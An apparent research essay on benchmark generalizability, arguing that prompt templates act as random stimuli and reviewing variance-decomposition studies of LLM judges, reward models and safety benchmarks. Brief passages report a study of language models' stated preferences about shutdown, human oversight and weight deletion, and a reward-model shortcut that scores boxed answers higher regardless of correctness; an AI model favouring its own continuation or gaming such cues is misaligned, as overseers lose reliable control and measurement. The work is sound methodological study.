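Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, replaced Clark's approximations with a mixed-effects model that has random effects for both participants and stimuli. They applied it to hypothetical data and several well-known experiments, and showed that leaving out either source of variation substantially biases the results. Wolsiefer, Westfall and Judd (2016) point out that a significant result in a test of implicit attitudes may therefore fail to replicate with different but comparable stimuli.

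Brain imaging gives a measured example of how much can change. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reviewed 100 experiments and found 63 that should have treated their stimuli as random. They knew of no original study in the field that had done so with participants and stimuli together. For simple balanced designs, their analysis implies that the usual method understates the error variance by a factor of about

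(E + mP + nS) / (E + mP + S)

where E, P and S are the variances due to noise, participants and stimuli, n is the number of participants and m the number of stimuli. Take invented values of 1 for E and 0.1 for both P and S, with 20 stimuli. With 25 participants the factor is 1.8, and the test statistic, which grows with the square root, is about 1.3 times too large. With 100 participants it is twice too large.

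Westfall and colleagues then reanalyzed real brain scans. In one experiment, 111 people looked at 20 angry or fearful faces and three geometric shapes. The usual analysis found that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded more to faces than to shapes, with an effect 26 times its standard error. Adding random effects for stimuli reduced that ratio to 2.8. For the smaller difference between angry and fearful faces, the ratio fell from 3.3 to 0.7, which is indistinguishable from chance. The estimated responses barely changed, but their uncertainty grew. Out of 100 brain regions, the number where responses to faces and shapes differed by more than three standard errors dropped from 59 to 2.

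In another experiment, participants solved arithmetic problems from a pool of more than 7,000 and listened to stories, with nearly everyone hearing the same six. Modeling the stimuli lowered the average test statistic by 4% for the arithmetic and by 45% for the stories. This is good evidence that the correction depends on the number of stimuli and doesn't simply weaken every result. Some of the drops may be too large, though, because in many of the experiments all participants saw the stimuli in the same order, and the analysis then attributes order effects to the stimuli.

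In simulations with no more than 64 participants and at least 16 stimuli, the usual analysis gave false positives up to 65% of the time instead of the nominal 5%. A reward model benchmark with thousands of items and one or two templates is even more unbalanced. How much this inflates its false positive rate depends on how strongly templates and reward models interact, which can't be estimated from brain scans.

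### The fallacy in claims about GPT-4

Ball and colleagues apply Clark's argument to GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They gave it lists that randomly mixed the words "mango" and "peach" and asked how many times "mango" appeared. The question came before the list in one wording and after it in the other. They ran 500 trials for each combination of wording and list length, with a new list each time.

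For lists of 20 words, GPT-4 counted correctly in 48.2% of trials with the question first and 76.2% with the list first. The usual 95% margin of error on the first figure is ±4.4 points, which accounts only for the choice of lists. With the question first, but with "airedale" and "aspidistra" replacing the fruits, accuracy was 29.6%. In multiplication, GPT-4 got 80% of products right when a four-digit number came before a two-digit one, and 69% when the two-digit number came first.

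Ball and colleagues also ran the counting task on GPT-3.5, and the wording affected it differently. For lists of 15 words with the question first, GPT-3.5 scored 61.8% and GPT-4 scored 61.2%. With the list first, GPT-4 rose to 88.6% while GPT-3.5 fell to 55.6%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. A test that used only one wording would therefore have found either almost no gap between the models or a gap of 33 points, depending on the wording chosen.

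Ball and colleagues conclude that a measured accuracy applies only to the exact conditions of the test unless someone shows otherwise, and that experience with people is a poor guide to which changes in those conditions are harmless. Their evidence is narrow because it comes from older models that answered directly, without a prompt to reason step by step, on tasks such as counting and sorting that may be unusually hard for this type of model. Two wordings are also too few to estimate how much accuracy varies across wordings in general. Ball and colleagues suggest generating many rewordings automatically and adding the resulting variance to the margin of error.

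### Can hand-picked stimuli count as random?

Tal Yarkoni, one of the researchers behind the brain-imaging reanalysis, later made a much broader criticism in *The Generalizability Crisis*. Psychologists state most of their hypotheses in words and test them with statistics. In a passage reprinted in *“The Generalizability Crisis” in the human sciences*, Yarkoni writes that the test bears on the hypothesis only if both refer to roughly the same set of possible observations, and that in most studies they don't. Yarkoni (2020), in *Induction is not optional (if you’re using inferential statistics)*, traces many of psychology's problems to this mismatch, including the failure of well-known findings to replicate.

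Westfall and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with two titles for the same imaginary paper. The first title reports that a brain region reacts more to three listed nouns, such as "chair", than to three listed verbs, such as "run". The second reports that the region reacts more to nouns than to verbs in general. Nearly every researcher would choose the second title, but the usual statistics support only the first.

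Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022), in *There is no generalizability crisis*, reply that Yarkoni's standard is impossible to meet. They argue that a concept like persuasion isn't the sum of the ways to measure it, and nobody can list all of those ways, so there is no universe to sample from. In their view, psychologists already have workable approaches to generalizability: trying to refute a theory or trying to confirm it. Yarkoni had answered an earlier criticism from Lakens by insisting that anyone who uses inferential statistics is already reasoning from a sample to something larger. *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021) argues that generalization comes from a theory that explains what different cases have in common, and that more cases cannot replace such a theory. It adds that past observations are an especially weak guide in psychology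 because people behave differently once they know more.

Both replies carry over to templates in part. A universe of prompts does exist for some claims about reward models. A company that wants to know how a reward model handles its customers' messages can sample randomly from its logs, and Malik and colleagues did something similar by starting from questions real users had asked. No such records exist for the frame that turns a dataset on ethics into preference items, since users never type it. A theory would help there. If method A wins because it has learned to prefer long answers, its lead should shrink in templates that ask for one sentence, and testing that prediction doesn't require a random sample of templates. Reward models also change, as people do. Developers retrain them, and a template that last year's models failed on may be in the training data of this year's.

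A more technical objection is that treating stimuli as random seems to presuppose that someone drew them at random, which researchers rarely do. Wells and Windschitl answer that the statistics don't require random sampling, and add that experimenters rarely draw their participants at random either. Westfall and colleagues define a factor as random if the experiment tests only some of its possible members. By that definition, stimuli are random if others would have served the purpose just as well, even if the researcher chose the ones in the experiment carefully.

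This settles which analysis fits the claim, but it does not make the sample of templates typical. Ten templates from one author will share that author's habits, so they will probably vary less than templates by different people. The resulting interval will then be too narrow for the broad claim, though still less misleading than one that ignores variation among templates. Automatic rewording has a similar limit, because it captures only the variation in one language model's paraphrases. A better approach is to fix a procedure that other people can repeat, such as asking thirty people who don't know the hypothesis to write one template each. The universe is then all the templates that procedure would produce.

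### Stimulus plots

Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, thinks psychologists have been asking the wrong question about stimuli for sixty years. The post describes *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, a paper with Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis. By their account, earlier researchers tried to make the average effect hold for stimuli outside the experiment, which led to calls for dozens or hundreds of stimuli and more elaborate models. Researchers got little advice on how to pick stimuli and assumed that the ones they had were representative. Simonsohn and colleagues would instead choose stimuli to check that an effect occurs for the reason the researcher proposes. For that purpose, five to ten well-chosen stimuli can be more than enough, and the consistency of the effect across them matters more than its average.

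Their main tool is a plot with one point per stimulus, sorted by the size of the effect. A line shows how far the points would spread by chance if the true effect were the same for every stimulus. One example is a 2022 study of whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret misdeed if the misdeed was intentional. It used 20 pairs of short stories and reported average ratings of 3.20 for intentional acts and 2.55 for unintentional ones. In the reanalysis, 11 of the 20 pairs showed a significant effect on their own, and nearly half showed roughly no effect.

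The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that participants wanted to get the man help, which has nothing to do with punishing misdeeds. The pair of stories with the lowest effect, which was slightly in the wrong direction, was about a woman who surprised her husband with opera tickets. That is hardly a misdeed. These explanations are guesses, as Simonsohn says, but a follow-up study could test them, and no one could have arrived at them from the average alone.

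An average effect near zero can also conceal large effects for individual stimuli. In a second study, students chose partners for a task from photographs of people in expansive or constricted poses. On average, pose made almost no difference for Black partners, whom students chose 23% of the time in one pose and 22% in the other, but it had a significant effect in one direction or the other for about half of them individually. Students chose one Black partner 47% of the time when his pose was constricted and 13% when it was expansive. Similarly, two reward models with equal average accuracy may each far outperform the other on different templates.

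Simonsohn and colleagues make a persuasive case for plotting the results for each stimulus. A researcher can do this and also fit a random effect for templates, and the plot needs no data beyond the existing scores. The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the number of stimuli, because they have different claims in mind. Five templates that vary answer length and hold other things equal may be enough to show that method A's advantage doesn't depend on length, but they are rarely enough to estimate how large the advantage is in general.

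### Five templates or twenty

Suppose method A produces a reward model that beats method B's by 4 points of accuracy on average, and the lead varies between templates with a standard deviation of 5 points. The 95% interval for the average lead is

4 ± t × 5 / √(number of templates)

where t comes from a standard table and is larger when there are few templates. With five templates t is 2.78, and the interval runs from about −2.2 to 10.2 points, so the data are compatible with B being better. With twenty, t is 2.09 and the interval runs from about 1.7 to 6.3. Nine would be just enough to exclude zero, if the average and the standard deviation stayed the same.

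The interval assumes that the templates are independent draws from the population the claim is about. If one person wrote all twenty, or if they are five templates with three light paraphrases of each, the effective number of templates is lower. The interval also assumes that the leads roughly follow a normal distribution, and five values are too few to check this. If every template contains the same items, the interval leaves out chance variation from the choice of items, because that choice affects all the templates alike.

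The interval from 1.7 to 6.3 describes only the average lead across templates. If each template has 500 items and the two reward models disagree on a fifth of them, each template's lead has a standard error of about 2 points. If the true lead were 4 points in every template, chance would spread the twenty observed leads from about 0.3 to 7.7, with a standard deviation of about 2. The observed standard deviation of 5 is much larger. If the true leads are normally distributed, it implies that B is really ahead in about one template in five, which matters to anyone who plans to use a single template.

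A very different pattern can produce the same summary numbers. If A leads by 1.5 points in sixteen templates and by 14 points in the other four, the average is again 4 and the standard deviation is 5.1. A plot would show the four outliers. If all four asked for a bulleted list, we would suspect that A has learned to reward bullet points, and the next step would be to test more templates with and without that request.

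A tester who can use only a few templates could choose them by kind, such as questions, commands and prompts that put the content before the instruction. Statisticians call this stratified selection, and it ensures that the templates don't all happen to be questions. But with only one template of each kind, a difference between a question and a command could be due to the kind or to the particular wording. Wells and Windschitl found the same ambiguity in studies that used one man and one woman. A tester needs at least two templates of each kind to begin to separate the effect of kind from that of wording.

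## Studies that estimate how much variance comes from prompts, judges and tasks

How many templates a test needs depends on how much results vary between templates, which has to be measured. In 2026, several researchers ran crossed studies of language models and judges and divided the variation into components. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, attributes less than 5% of the variance in a safety test to the wording of prompts. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, finds that 87.6% of the variance separating one language model's stated preferences from another's depends on the format of the question. These figures can both be right because the two researchers varied different things and divided by different totals. Neither researcher measured a trained reward model.

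### Judges and wordings in a safety test

Messing used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers 12 kinds of hazard, such as hate speech and self-harm. Four language models each answered 36 of the questions. After Messing dropped three refusals, 141 items remained, each consisting of a question and one model's answer. Three judges labeled every item safe or unsafe eight times for each combination of five wordings of the judging instruction and three temperatures (settings that control how random a language model's output is). The study produced 50,760 labels and cost about $12.

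The interaction between item and judge accounted for 43.9% of the total variance in the labels. The judges therefore disagreed mainly about which particular answers were safe, and much less about the overall share of safe answers. Repeated runs and other leftover variation made up about 28%, and stable differences between items about 18%. Wording contributed about 4%, nearly all through its interaction with items. Messing projects that using one judge instead of three would raise the error variance of the average safety rate by 106%, while doubling the number of items would cut it by 38.7%.

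The percentages are fragile. About 94% of the labels were "safe", so a few borderline answers produced most of the variance. On the log-odds scale, the share for the interaction between item and judge rises from 44% to 87%. Messing also ran a smaller test on 24 items to check whether weak judges had caused the disagreement. Three newer and stronger judges disagreed more, and the interaction accounted for 60.6% of the variance. But for the original three judges it accounted for 23.8% on the same items, little more than half its share in the main study, so the share seems to depend a lot on which borderline answers are in the sample.

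In this result, "prompt" means the instruction given to the judge. The questions put to the four tested models never changed, so the 4% is not direct evidence about templated questions. A Claude model wrote the alternative instructions as close paraphrases. Messing treats the estimate as a lower bound because researchers writing their own instructions might vary them more.

How much variance comes from judges also depends on whether they give ratings or choose between answers. Messing had the same three judges assess 150 items about political ideology, once with ratings from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between two answers. The interaction between item and judge accounted for 12.8% of the variance for ratings and 29.7% for choices. For choices, the judges' overall leanings added another 20.7%. The interaction between item and wording was small for both, at 2.8% for ratings and 3.7% for choices.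 The figures for choices are more relevant to reward model benchmarks, which also compare answers, but a bias toward the answer shown second probably inflates them. Even after Messing balanced the order, the judges picked the second answer 66% of the time.

Judges agree more on some qualities than on others. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models scored the same call transcripts on several qualities. On average, differences between the calls accounted for 34.4% of the variance in scores, and the rest came from the models and their interaction with particular calls. For sentiment, differences between the calls accounted for 74%.

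### A small wording effect that can still reorder models

Messing also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Chat v3.1 on 200 MMLU questions, using five wordings and three temperatures, with eight runs of each combination. A program checked the 72,000 answers. Differences in difficulty between questions on similar subjects accounted for 43.4% of the variance, the interaction between question and model for 20.6%, and repeated runs for 19.8%. Wording on its own accounted for 0.5%, which Messing calls negligible.

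That description is fair for estimating a model's average accuracy but misleading for ranking models, because differences between models also accounted for only 0.5% of the variance, and the interaction between wording and model accounted for 1.5%. The total variance of one answer's score was 0.144, so the models' average accuracies typically differed from their mean by √(0.005 × 0.144), or 2.7 percentage points, while a change of wording typically moved one model relative to the others by √(0.015 × 0.144), or 4.6 points.

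These shares imply a generalizability coefficient between a quarter and a third for a test with one wording and an unlimited number of questions, depending on the adjustment for having only three models. Both components are rough estimates, and Messing notes that wording mattered little for two of the three models. Still, the components are close to the 3 and 4 points in the invented reward model example, where a single template gave a coefficient of about a third.

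### Why more items can make an interval worse

In one of Messing's simulations, a researcher picks one wording, one judge and one temperature at random, scores some items and calculates the usual 95% confidence interval. The interval contained the true average 45% of the time with 20 items, but only 5% of the time with 2,000.

The variances that Messing put into the simulation explain the drop in coverage. The choice of wording, judge and temperature typically shifts the average score by about 0.23, regardless of the number of items. The interval extends about 0.15 either way with 20 items and about 0.015 with 2,000, so adding items narrows the interval around a value that is usually wrong. Using three wordings and modeling the variation between them raised coverage only to about 52%, because there was still only one judge and one temperature. Using three judges as well raised it to about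 84%, and also using three temperatures raised it to the intended level.

Messing made the three effects large and equal to make each step visible, so the 5% is not an estimate for real benchmarks. The results on real data were milder. For each combination of one wording, one temperature and one judge or tested model, Messing calculated the usual interval and checked whether it contained the average over a wider set of combinations. Coverage was 49% for the ideology ratings, 80% for the safety labels and 93% for MMLU. MMLU coverage was high because wording hardly affected two of the three models, but Messing warns that the intervals are still too narrow for ranking models with similar scores.

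Unmeasured variation also benefits developers who report selectively. In another simulation, based on the ideology ratings, a developer submits ten model variants and publishes the best score. With one wording and one judge, this inflates the score by 0.26 on the five-point scale. Averaging over eight wordings reduces this inflation by only 12%, while averaging over three judges reduces it by 30%, because most of the exploitable variation in these data comes from the judges.

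### Five formats for the same preferences

Hung studied what language models answer when someone asks about their preferences. Eight models responded to questions about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, human oversight and repetitive work. Hung asked about each outcome in five formats, five times each:

- The model chooses between two described outcomes.
- The model collects points at a cost that rises in numbered steps, and Hung records where it stops.
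- The cost rises in the same way, but words describe the steps.
- The model states how much of one outcome it would trade for another.
- The model predicts which of two outcomes it would choose.

Hung measured each model's profile, meaning the pattern of its scores across the 15 outcomes. Because the formats use different scales, Hung first rescaled each model's scores within each format. The largest identified component was the interaction between format and outcome, at 29.7% of the total variance, which means that a format tends to favor certain outcomes for all the models. The interaction between model and outcome, the part of a model's profile that stays the same across formats, accounted for 2.7%. The three-way interaction of model, format and outcome accounted for 18.6%.

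The headline figure of about 87.6% is calculated from only the last two components, as 18.6 / (18.6 + 2.7), allowing for rounding. These two components make up about a fifth of the total variance. The rest is mostly noise between repeated runs and patterns that all the models share.

Noise alone would push this ratio above zero. To measure this effect, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which every model had one fixed profile and the format made no difference. The simulated ratio averaged 27.8% and was below 36.5% in 95% of the studies, well below the observed 87.6%. The observed ratio stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung removed any one format, any one model, or four outcomes that didn't suit one of the formats.

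The generalizability coefficient for a profile was 0.348 with five formats and five runs, and 0.051 with one format and one run. Doubling the runs from five to ten would raise the coefficient from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the formats would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats, but that projection is rough because the five formats behave more like three than like five independent draws. Averaged over models, the profile from choosing between outcomes correlated at 0.99 with the profile from predicting the choice, and the profiles from the two formats with rising costs correlated at 0.86 with each other. The profile from choosing correlated with those from the two rising-cost formats at only 0.01 and −0.29.

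The decomposition required a score in every cell, so it leaves out three of the eight models. Hermes gave usable answers only 37.1% of the time, often because it hit the length limit. Claude refused 18.4% of the questions and gave a trade-off of exactly zero in every answer that Hung could score. Llama also lacked some scores. These models were excluded partly because they failed or refused to answer in certain formats, so format may matter even more across all eight models than across the remaining five.

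The coefficient also varied widely between outcomes. It was 0.894 for human oversight, so the differences between models on that question mostly remained when the format changed. For four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights, Hung could not separate any stable difference between models from noise.

Hung's result doesn't show that a new format would change which model has the higher average score, because the rescaling removed all differences in average score before the analysis. The closest equivalent in a reward model test is whether a reward model fails on the same items when the template changes. It might fail on quite different items and still keep its rank, since gains and losses on individual items tend to cancel out over thousands of items.

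### Benchmarks, scaffolds and response formats

*Safety Under Scaffolding* is closer to a leaderboard because it measures the language models themselves. It tests six models, each queried directly and through three scaffolds, on four safety benchmarks, with 60,112 scored responses. The main analysis gave a coefficient of 0.251 for a model's average safety score, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interaction between model and benchmark was the largest component, at 58.8% of the random variance, so the models' order depended heavily on the benchmark. The projected coefficient for a study with eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks is only 0.51, though this projection is subject to the uncertainty in the original estimates.

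In a second analysis of the same experiment, the interaction between model and benchmark accounts for 1.9% of the variance. The first analysis used 80 averages, one for each combination of model, scaffold and benchmark, and averaging hundreds of responses had removed most of the variation between individual questions. The second used the individual responses, and 77.6% of their variance remained after accounting for models, scaffolds, benchmarks and their two-way interactions. The interaction is a smaller percentage in the second analysis because the total variance is larger, and it can change a ranking just as much.

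The choice of scaffold accounts for 0.5% of the variance in individual responses, but here too the effects on particular models and tests can be large. One scaffold, called map-reduce, splits a task between several calls to a model and merges the results. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

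Part of the reason may be that map-reduce removed the answer options from most of the intermediate calls, which turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. A separate experiment with five models compared the two formats on the same questions. Scores on the open-ended versions were 19.6 points higher on sycophancy and 4.8 points higher on a test of social bias, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a judge scored the open-ended ones, so these gaps aren't purely due to the question format.

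### Rewordings and different requests

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 language models for uses of a plastic bottle, 100 times with each of ten prompts. Some prompts were light rewordings, while others differed substantially. An automated scorer rated the originality of the ideas. Prompts accounted for 36.4% of the variance in originality, models for 40.9%, their interaction for 12.1% and repeated runs for 10.6%.

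Four of the ten prompts were minor variations on the first: a paraphrase, an added formatting rule, a different order of information and a version with typing errors. All four produced about the same originality as the first. The gains came from prompts that changed the request, for example by telling the model to avoid generic ideas or to act as the most creative person in the world. These changes therefore account for most of the 36.4% of variance in originality that prompts explained. Prompts explained only 4.2% of the variance in the number of ideas, which none of them was meant to change.

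A change of prompt can also have a small effect on average but a large effect in particular cases. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, using several prompting strategies. They measured error as the squared difference between these ratings and estimates of how much each teacher's students had learned. The prompting strategy accounted for 2% of the variance in this error and the choice of model for 7%, but the interaction of model, strategy and transcript accounted for 14%. The 95% interval for the 2% estimate ran from 0 to 58%, so the data can't rule out a large overall effect of prompting.

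### How prompts can matter both very little and a great deal

The studies differ in what they changed, what they measured and which total they divided by.

| Study | Object of measurement | What changed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messing, safety | A question with its answer | Wording of the judge's instruction | All variance in labels | Under 5% |
| Messing, MMLU | A question | Wording of the prompt | All variance in right and wrong answers | 0.5%, plus 1.5% in interaction with models |
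| Hung | A model's profile over 15 outcomes | Format of the question | Variance specific to each model's profile | 87.6% |
| *Safety Under Scaffolding* | A language model | Benchmark | Random variance in 80 averages | 58.8% in interaction with models |
| Haase and colleagues, originality | A response to one task | Rewordings and different requests | All variance in originality scores | 36.4% |
| Hardy and Kim | A rating task and transcript | Prompting strategy | Variance in squared error | 2% |

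Paraphrases usually had small effects on average scores, while changes to the request or the response format had large ones. This pattern is plausible for reward models too, but only one row of the table isolates it, and that study, by Haase and colleagues, used a single creative task. Replacing "Is the following statement reasonable to say?" with a close paraphrase is a mild change. Presenting the same statement as an answer to a request for advice is closer to what Hung did, because it changes what counts as a good answer.

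The total used to calculate the percentages matters just as much. In the invented reward model example, the template accounts for 1.2% of the variance of a single score, its interaction with the reward models for 0.8%, and the reward models for only 0.4%. The interaction is about twice as large as the reward models' share, which is why a single template ranked them so poorly. A researcher who compared the template's effects only with the total variance could still truthfully report that templates hardly matter.

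A ranking can be more stable even where prompts have a large effect. If we treat the 12 models in the creative task as the objects of measurement, the published shares imply a coefficient of 40.9 / (40.9 + 12.1), or about 0.77, for a test with one prompt. On MMLU, where wording accounted for only 0.5% of the variance, the coefficient was between a quarter and a third. Most of the creative prompts' effect raised or lowered all the models together, which doesn't change their order. The comparison shows that the percentage of variance due to prompts is a poor guide to whether a ranking will hold. It doesn't show that creative tasks give more reliable rankings in general, because Haase and colleagues also tested a more varied group, from a small 12-billion-parameter model to some of the strongest available, while Messing's three models had similar accuracy.

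Researchers also disagree about what to include in the prompt component. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses a nested design in which each item has its own set of altered prompts, so the component combines the general effect of a change with its effect on that item. According to Messing, *Brittlebench* finds that changes which preserve meaning account for up to half of the variance in performance. Counting similar effects in Messing's own MMLU analysis would raise the prompt component from 0.5% to 9.6%, by adding the interactions of wording with questions (7.6%) and with models (1.5%). *Brittlebench* describes its prompt component as an upper bound, while Messing describes the safety estimate as a lower bound.

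Anand objects that Messing treats the item as the object of measurement, which assesses the quality of labels rather than the validity of a benchmark. The criticism fits the safety study. A company checking whether a certain answer is safe wants to measure differences between answers, but those differences are a source of error when it wants to know which model is safer. The MMLU study contains the variance components needed to rank models, but Messing uses them mainly to plan how to estimate an average.

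Messing's MMLU study estimates the variance component that can change a ranking, but for language models rather than reward models. Its results suggest caution when scores are close. Hung's 87.6% and the 4% from the safety test don't measure this component.

### Trained reward models

The components above come from language models that answer questions or act as judges. They may not apply to trained reward models, which normally lack the variation between runs that made up 20% of the variance on MMLU and 31% in Hung's study. Without that variation, the other MMLU shares would each be a quarter larger, even if wording affected the ranking no more than before. Only tests on trained reward models can show whether they are more or less sensitive to wording than language models.

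*Poolwise* (2026) divides the scores of trained reward models into variation between prompts and variation between answers to the same prompt. On HelpSteer, a dataset of answers with human ratings, a reward model's average score for a prompt correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. On Reddit posts, the correlation was 0.08 to 0.24. These correlations matter when comparing scores across prompts, for example to decide which prompts to keep in a training set. They matter less for pairwise accuracy, because both answers in a pair share a prompt. The prompts are different questions, not rewordings of the same question, so this split can't show how much a new template would change a ranking.

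Zhou and Li varied the wording of prompts for trained reward models. Each of their test cases has four answers in different styles and a prompt written to suit each style. Every prompt comes in three paraphrases, which makes 12 prompts per case. With scores from all 24 of their reward model configurations, an analyst could estimate how much paraphrasing changes the results for particular items. But each prompt has its own paraphrases, so the design is nested and can't isolate the effect of a template that many items share, which would take a crossed design.

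A first estimate can be inexpensive. Messing took a subset of the ideology data with 30 items and three wordings, costing about $16, and checked how well it predicted the results of the full $75 study. The subset was enough to identify the largest variance components for both scoring methods. The projected error variance was within 6% of the full result when judges chose between answers, but about 25% too low when they gave ratings, partly because some minor components were estimated as zero in the small sample. A pilot with reward models could skip the repeated runs and use the same effort to test more templates.

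## Controlled experiments that reword or re-template the same items

The direct way to learn how much wording matters is to score an item with a reward model, reword it, and score it again. Differences in difficulty between items then cancel out. It is hard to change the wording without also changing which answer is better, and researchers have managed this with varying success.

### Paraphrases of RewardBench items

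*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to items from the original RewardBench and compared pairwise accuracy before and after. Some transformations wrap the prompt and answers in fixed text, such as rows of quotation marks. Others imitate everyday variation, including paraphrases, typing errors and speech transcription mistakes. Still others apply to only one kind of item, such as renaming the variables in a program. Several are designed to mislead the reward model. These usually caused the largest drops in accuracy, but they test resistance to manipulation more than generalization to ordinary prompts.

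For the paraphrases, the language model Llama-3-70B rewrote the prompt and both answers. It changed "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" to "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea", and the preferred answer from "Dolphin and shark" to "Shark and dolphin". The table shows the results for a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained in the standard way on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers from open-ended conversations.

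| RewardBench category | Original accuracy | Drop from paraphrasing, in points | Average drop from other transformations, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Chat Hard (subtler differences) | 70.6% | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 4.9 | 21.9 |

Paraphrasing lowered this model's scores by about 5 to 12 points. The figure for reasoning is puzzling because that category consists of mathematics and code, which Wu and colleagues say elsewhere they did not paraphrase.

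They also tested ten of the highest-ranked reward models of late 2024, seven that output a score and three language models that pick the better of two answers. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model from 91% to 75% and that of InternLM2-20B from 88% to 80%, so InternLM2-20B went from 3 points behind to 5 points ahead. The scoring model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

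Milder changes affected accuracy much less. Deleting a random word from the prompt and from each answer lowered accuracy by at most 4 points for any of the ten models, and adding quotation marks changed it by at most 4 points in either direction. Paraphrasing may have a larger effect because reward models rely on phrasings common in their training data, which a paraphrase replaces throughout. Llama may also have changed the relative quality of the answers when paraphrasing them, for example by tidying up a clumsy rejected answer or dropping a detail from a preferred one. Wu and colleagues checked the paraphrases by hand only on a small scale, so the drops may overstate how sensitive the models are to wording alone.

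The paraphrase results give a first rough estimate, for reward models, of the variance component that can change a ranking. For six of the scoring models and one of the language models that compare answers, accuracy drops by an average of 12 points, with a standard deviation of about 3. If we treat the original and paraphrased versions as two templates, the difference between their effects has a standard deviation √2 times that of one effect. A template therefore typically moves a reward model by about 2 points relative to the others, half the value in the invented example. Original and paraphrased accuracy correlate at about 0.9 across the seven models, or 0.8 without the weakest one, so this paraphrase would mostly preserve their ranking, although close pairs could change places. The estimate rests on one paraphraser and seven models, so it could easily be off by a factor of two.

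### The mathematics items and their answer formats

In every mathematics item in RewardBench, the correct solution puts its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command, and the wrong solution puts it under the heading "Answer". One item asks for an angle of a triangle drawn inside a circle, where one side is the diameter and another angle is 14°. The preferred solution ends with 76° in a box, while the rejected one has 90° under the heading. This is a flaw because a reward model that simply scored boxed answers higher would get every item right without doing any mathematics.

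Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the reasoning unchanged. The accuracy of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model fell from above 95% to 73%, the largest drop among the ten models. A larger Skywork model fell from 91% to 71%, and three others lost 13 to 15 points. InternLM2-20B rose from 94% to 95%. URM, another 8-billion-parameter model, was the most accurate before the swap, at 98%, but InternLM2-20B was the most accurate after it. The raw scores also suggest that the format caused the drops, since after the swap correct solutions, which had lost the box, tended to lose reward and wrong ones tended to gain it.

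The swapped test isn't neutral either, because the box now counts against the correct solution. A fair test would give both solutions the same format. If the box helps whichever solution has it by about the same amount, Skywork's accuracy on such a test would probably lie between 73% and 95%. More items of the same kind could not have revealed the problem, because format and correctness went together in all of them. Simonsohn wants researchers to choose stimuli that rule out this kind of confound. Until they do, a training method that improves a reward model's mathematics and one that trains it to score boxed answers higher can produce the same result.

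### Training reward models to ignore wording

Wu and colleagues also tried to make reward models less sensitive to wording. They had Llama paraphrase each training answer and minimized

(score − rating)² + 10 × (score − score of the paraphrase)²

The first term pulls the score toward the answer's rating. The second penalizes the reward model for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. Only the answers were paraphrased, because paraphrasing the prompts had worked less well in early trials.

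Paraphrasing lowered the new model's accuracy by less than the standard model's on Chat (1.4 points, compared with 5.0) and Safety (3.9, compared with 11.8), but by almost as much on Chat Hard (6.4, compared with 6.6). These figures overstate the improvement, because the new model was also 2 to 6 points less accurate on the original items, depending on the category. Subtracting each drop from the original accuracy gives a rough accuracy on the paraphrased items of about 89% for both models on Chat, 73% for the standard model and 75% for the new one on Safety, and 64% and 60% on Chat Hard. The new model is therefore more consistent across paraphrases, but not clearly more accurate on them.

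The results for the full set of transformations are more impressive, since the model had trained only on paraphrases. Average accuracy on the transformed items rose by 3 to 4 points on Chat, Chat Hard and Reasoning, but fell by 2 on Safety. When the two reward models each chose the best of 64 answers, or chose answers for further training, Llama-3-70B judged the new model's results better in up to 59% of cases. Llama-3-70B had also written the paraphrases.

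*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used a different kind of training data. A language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. The training data also includes pairs of answers matched with an unrelated question, which the reward model should score equally because neither is relevant. reWordBench was not yet public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from its description. Their main model was more accurate than models trained with the ordinary method or with RRM, an earlier robust method, on 21 of 23 transformations.

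When a weaker language model wrote the training pairs, the new method's accuracy fell 17.3 points, from 85.2% on RewardBench to 67.9% on the rebuilt benchmark. RRM fell 17.9 points, from 82.5% to 64.7%, and ordinary training fell 20.6 points, from 80.6% to 60.0%. Most of the new method's lead over RRM on the transformed items was therefore already present on the original ones. A method can rank first on a robustness benchmark largely because it is more accurate in general, so results need to include accuracy both before and after the transformation.

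### Rewording only the request

A cleaner experiment changes the request and keeps the answer fixed. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* with reward models that score recordings of a robot from 1 to 5 on how far it got in carrying out its instruction. In one example, the same recording scored at one end of the scale when the instruction was to pick up a radish and then place it in a pink bowl, and at the other end when the instruction was "After picking radish, place in pink bowl."

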